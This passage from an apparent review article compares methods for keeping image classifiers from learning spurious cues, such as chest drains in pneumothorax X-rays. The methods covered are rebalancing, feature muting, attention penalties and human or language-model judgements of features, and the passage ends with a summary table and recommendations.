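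Most gaze methods use a penalty to control which parts of the image the network relies on, as ActDiff and GradMask do. The mixed results with penalties are therefore a better guide to what gaze can achieve than the 0.82 from networks that learned to draw outlines.

### Labelling the spurious feature

Someone who already knows that drains are the problem can label the drains instead of the disease's location. With two diagnoses, this gives four groups, and training can give each group the same total weight. If $N$ is the number of images and $n_g$ the number in group $g$, each image in that group gets the weight

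$$w_g=\frac{N}{4n_g}.$$

In the hypothetical archive, the 40 patients with an untreated pneumothorax get a weight of 6.25 each, and the 760 with neither a drain nor the disease get 0.33. After weighting, the rule "drain means pneumothorax" is right half the time, so it no longer lowers the loss.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared this kind of rebalancing, done by repeating images from the rare groups, with more elaborate methods. In one task, the patient's sex matched the presence of fluid around the lungs in 95% of the training X-rays. On a test set that reversed this link, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.46 and rebalancing had 0.84. The two best methods, which also make the features for disease and sex statistically independent, reached 0.85, but their advantage over rebalancing was well within the variation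 between runs.

The elaborate methods had a clearer advantage on eye scans where the cue was an artificial image filter. Ordinary training scored 0.74, rebalancing 0.90 and the best combination 0.98. A filter changes the whole image, so no gaze map could have steered the network away from it. But Müller and Berens didn't test any form of location supervision, and all their remedies required a label for the cue.

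Rebalancing also needs counterexamples. If every pneumothorax patient had a drain and nobody else did, two of the four groups would be empty. Very small groups are also a problem, because the network trains on the same few patients repeatedly.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how to reduce shortcut learning with only 25 to 200 labelled images per group. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's features as a longer list in which most entries are zero, so that each entry tends to represent one recognizable thing. The researchers set the 1% of entries most correlated with the spurious cue to zero and left the classifier unchanged.

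In one test, colored bandages appeared in half of the images of benign skin lesions but almost never with malignant ones. A ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 34% before any correction and about 75% after muting, with either 25 or 200 labels per group. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups gave 21% with 25 labels and 73% with 200. But on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, an older network reached only 50% with muting, compared with 72% with balanced subsampling, both with 200 labels. The experiments also used another 200 labelled images per group for validation, although Ahsan and colleagues argue that this set is unnecessary because the number of entries they mute has little effect on the result.

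If a spurious cue appears in a specific part of an image, people can mark that area and train the network to ignore it. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, penalize the network's activations in the marked area. This is much faster than penalizing gradients. A ResNet-18 processed 37 batches per second with their penalty, 12.5 with the gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues, and 38.5 with no penalty.

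They also replaced the human masks with masks from a second network, trained on a small clean set (1% to 10% of the data) without the cue. The main network then learned to ignore whatever these masks marked as unimportant. When such a clean set is available, refitting the classifier on it is simpler and worth trying first.

### Judging what the network uses

People can also check a network's evidence after training, without knowing the spurious cue in advance. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) showed people a picture with the network's attribution map and asked, for example, whether the highlight was mainly on the bird. Two people judged each map, and the method used only the maps they agreed on.

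If $M$ is the old map and $M'$ the map during further training, the added losses are

$$L_{\text{yes}}=\sum M'(1-M),\qquad L_{\text{no}}=\sum M'M.$$

After a "yes", the network should keep looking where it looked before. After a "no", it should look somewhere else.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 28% to 72%. Boxes gave 66%, ActDiff with exact masks 65% and the gradient penalty 54%. With judgements on only 500 of the 4,795 training images, accuracy still reached 70%. On photographs of faces in which hair color predicted smiling, accuracy rose from 33% to 83%. Boxes around the eyes and mouth left it at 33%, perhaps because they often included hair.

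Most of the improvement came from the "yes" answers. With only the "no" loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 47%. The method therefore depends on the network already relying on the right features in some images. If a network always relied on drains, a radiologist would have little to approve. Although both datasets have group labels, Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with rebalancing, so it isn't clear whether yes-or-no judgements can replace group labels.

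When people judge features instead of images, each answer applies to many images. For Salient ImageNet, Singla and colleagues took the five internal features that best predicted each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Workers saw pictures that strongly activated a feature and decided whether the feature responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. They judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature to be core and 630 to be spurious. Workers have to judge a feature separately for each class, because one that responds to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "ski".

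Each feature's activation map then served as a mask for other pictures of the same class. In a second study, workers confirmed that the maps kept highlighting the same thing for 95% of the pairs. Both studies used five workers per pair, and together their roughly 50,000 judgements covered 1.28 million pictures, or about one for every 26.

The benefit for training is less certain. Singla and colleagues measured accuracy with random noise added outside the core region. Accuracy rose from 52% to 64% when they combined noise during training with a gradient penalty, but the training noise was in much the same places as the test noise. The gradient penalty alone raised accuracy to 54%, a gain within the variation between runs.

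### Masks and judgements from other models

Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, get their masks from a general segmentation model that responds to a text prompt such as "lungs". If $A_{\text{in}}$ is the network's average attention inside the mask and $A_{\text{out}}$ the average outside, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\;A_{\text{out}}-A_{\text{in}}).$$

It is zero whenever the organ gets more attention on average than its surroundings, so the network can still use some context and the mask doesn't have to be exact. Accuracy rose in nearly every comparison with ordinary training, for example from 80.6% to 88.3% for a ResNet on a collection of chest X-rays. But some differences are tiny. The breast ultrasound scores of 86.7% and 87.8% are consistent with a test set of 98 images, in which they would differ by one image.

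The robustness test changed brightness and contrast or added blur and noise, so it didn't show whether the model relied on a known spurious feature. A lung mask can't help with most drains, because they lie over the lungs and fall inside the mask.

Even a cue outside the organ can escape the penalty. Suppose the lungs cover 40% of an X-ray and a hospital's metal token covers 1%. If the token gets attention of 1 and the rest of the background gets none, the average attention outside the lungs is $1/60=0.017$. An average of 0.02 in the lungs is then enough to avoid the penalty, even though the token has more than half of the total attention. A stricter penalty on attention outside the organ would catch this, but it could also suppress useful context.

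Fel and colleagues used a language model to look for spurious features. They trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every pneumothorax patient had a drain and no one else did, so rebalancing was impossible. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of a pretrained X-ray network into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without pneumothorax. The language model then scored each feature from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be a spurious cue rather than evidence of the disease.

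It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. Some responded to drains, and others to heart-monitor leads, printed text or the image's border. The researchers used these features to estimate directions in the network's feature space, then penalized the classifier for relying on those directions.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the automatic method matched or exceeded the balanced result. But the test set had only 25 patients per group, so the margin of error around 56% is about 19 points either way. An accuracy of 56% on a yes-or-no question is also far too low for hospital use.

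The procedure also used some drain labels, although the language model never saw them. The researchers estimated the directions from 600 X-rays that they had balanced by drain and disease, and they tuned the method on validation patients with known drain status. A hospital that didn't suspect drains couldn't do either of these things. The experiment's most useful lesson may be that a short list of features is easy to review, since a radiologist could check 120 of them in an afternoon and correct the language model's mistakes.

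### Which source to use

The table compares these options. The results come from different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Source of supervision | What the user must know | Human effort | Measured change when the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of the disease (Saab and colleagues) | Exactly where the disease is | About 45 clicks per positive image | AUROC 0.46 to 0.82 |
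| Boxes (Saab and colleagues) | Roughly where the disease is | 2 clicks per positive image | AUROC 0.46 to 0.72; no gain for melanoma |
| Group labels and rebalancing (Müller and Berens) | What the cue is | One extra label per image, or a detector | AUROC 0.46 to 0.84 |
| Muted features (Ahsan and colleagues) | What the cue is | 25 labels per group, plus any validation set | Worst group 34% to 75% |
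| Yes-or-no judgements (Lee and colleagues) | What good evidence looks like | Two answers each for about 10% of images | Worst group 28% to 70% |
| Judged features (Singla and colleagues) | What belongs to each class | One answer per 26 images | Not tested |
| Organ masks (Hossain and colleagues) | Which organ matters | A text prompt | Not tested |
| Features scored by a language model (Fel and colleagues) | Nothing specific, in principle | Almost none | Worst group 33% to about 56%, with 25 patients per group |

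The choice depends mainly on whether the cue is known and where it lies.

1. If the cue is known and the archive has counterexamples, label it and rebalance. This is usually the cheapest option, and it works even when the cue covers the evidence or the whole image.
2. If the cue is known but counterexamples are missing, collect some, even a few dozen. Failing that, mark the cue and penalize its use, or mute the internal features that respond to it.
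3. If the cue is unknown and the disease has a clear boundary, outline a few hundred cases and train the network to draw the outline as well as make the diagnosis. For still images, this has much stronger evidence behind it than gaze.
4. If the cue is unknown and experts have little time, ask them to judge attribution maps or internal features, then confirm any suspicion by editing real images.
5. If the only worry is what lies outside the organ, such as printed text, try automatic organ masks first.

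Gaze makes most sense when outlining the evidence by hand is impractical. At 20 frames per second, 71 minutes of driving contains about 85,000 frames. Outlining the evidence at 45 seconds per frame would take over 1,000 hours, while an eye tracker records the driver's gaze during the drive. Gaze is also a reasonable choice when experts are about to label a new set of images anyway and the evidence is scattered or hard to outline. In both cases, the spurious cue should be somewhere people have no reason to look.

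A small gaze study can also help in planning another method, as when average gaze suggested that the outer lung would be a better mask. Such a study needs only a few readers and perhaps a hundred images, rather than a gaze map for every patient.

For drains on chest X-rays, a hospital with an archive of these images should first label the drains and rebalance the training data, then add outlines if the network still misses too many untreated patients. These methods should come before gaze because the cue is known, software can detect it, and radiologists often have to look at it.
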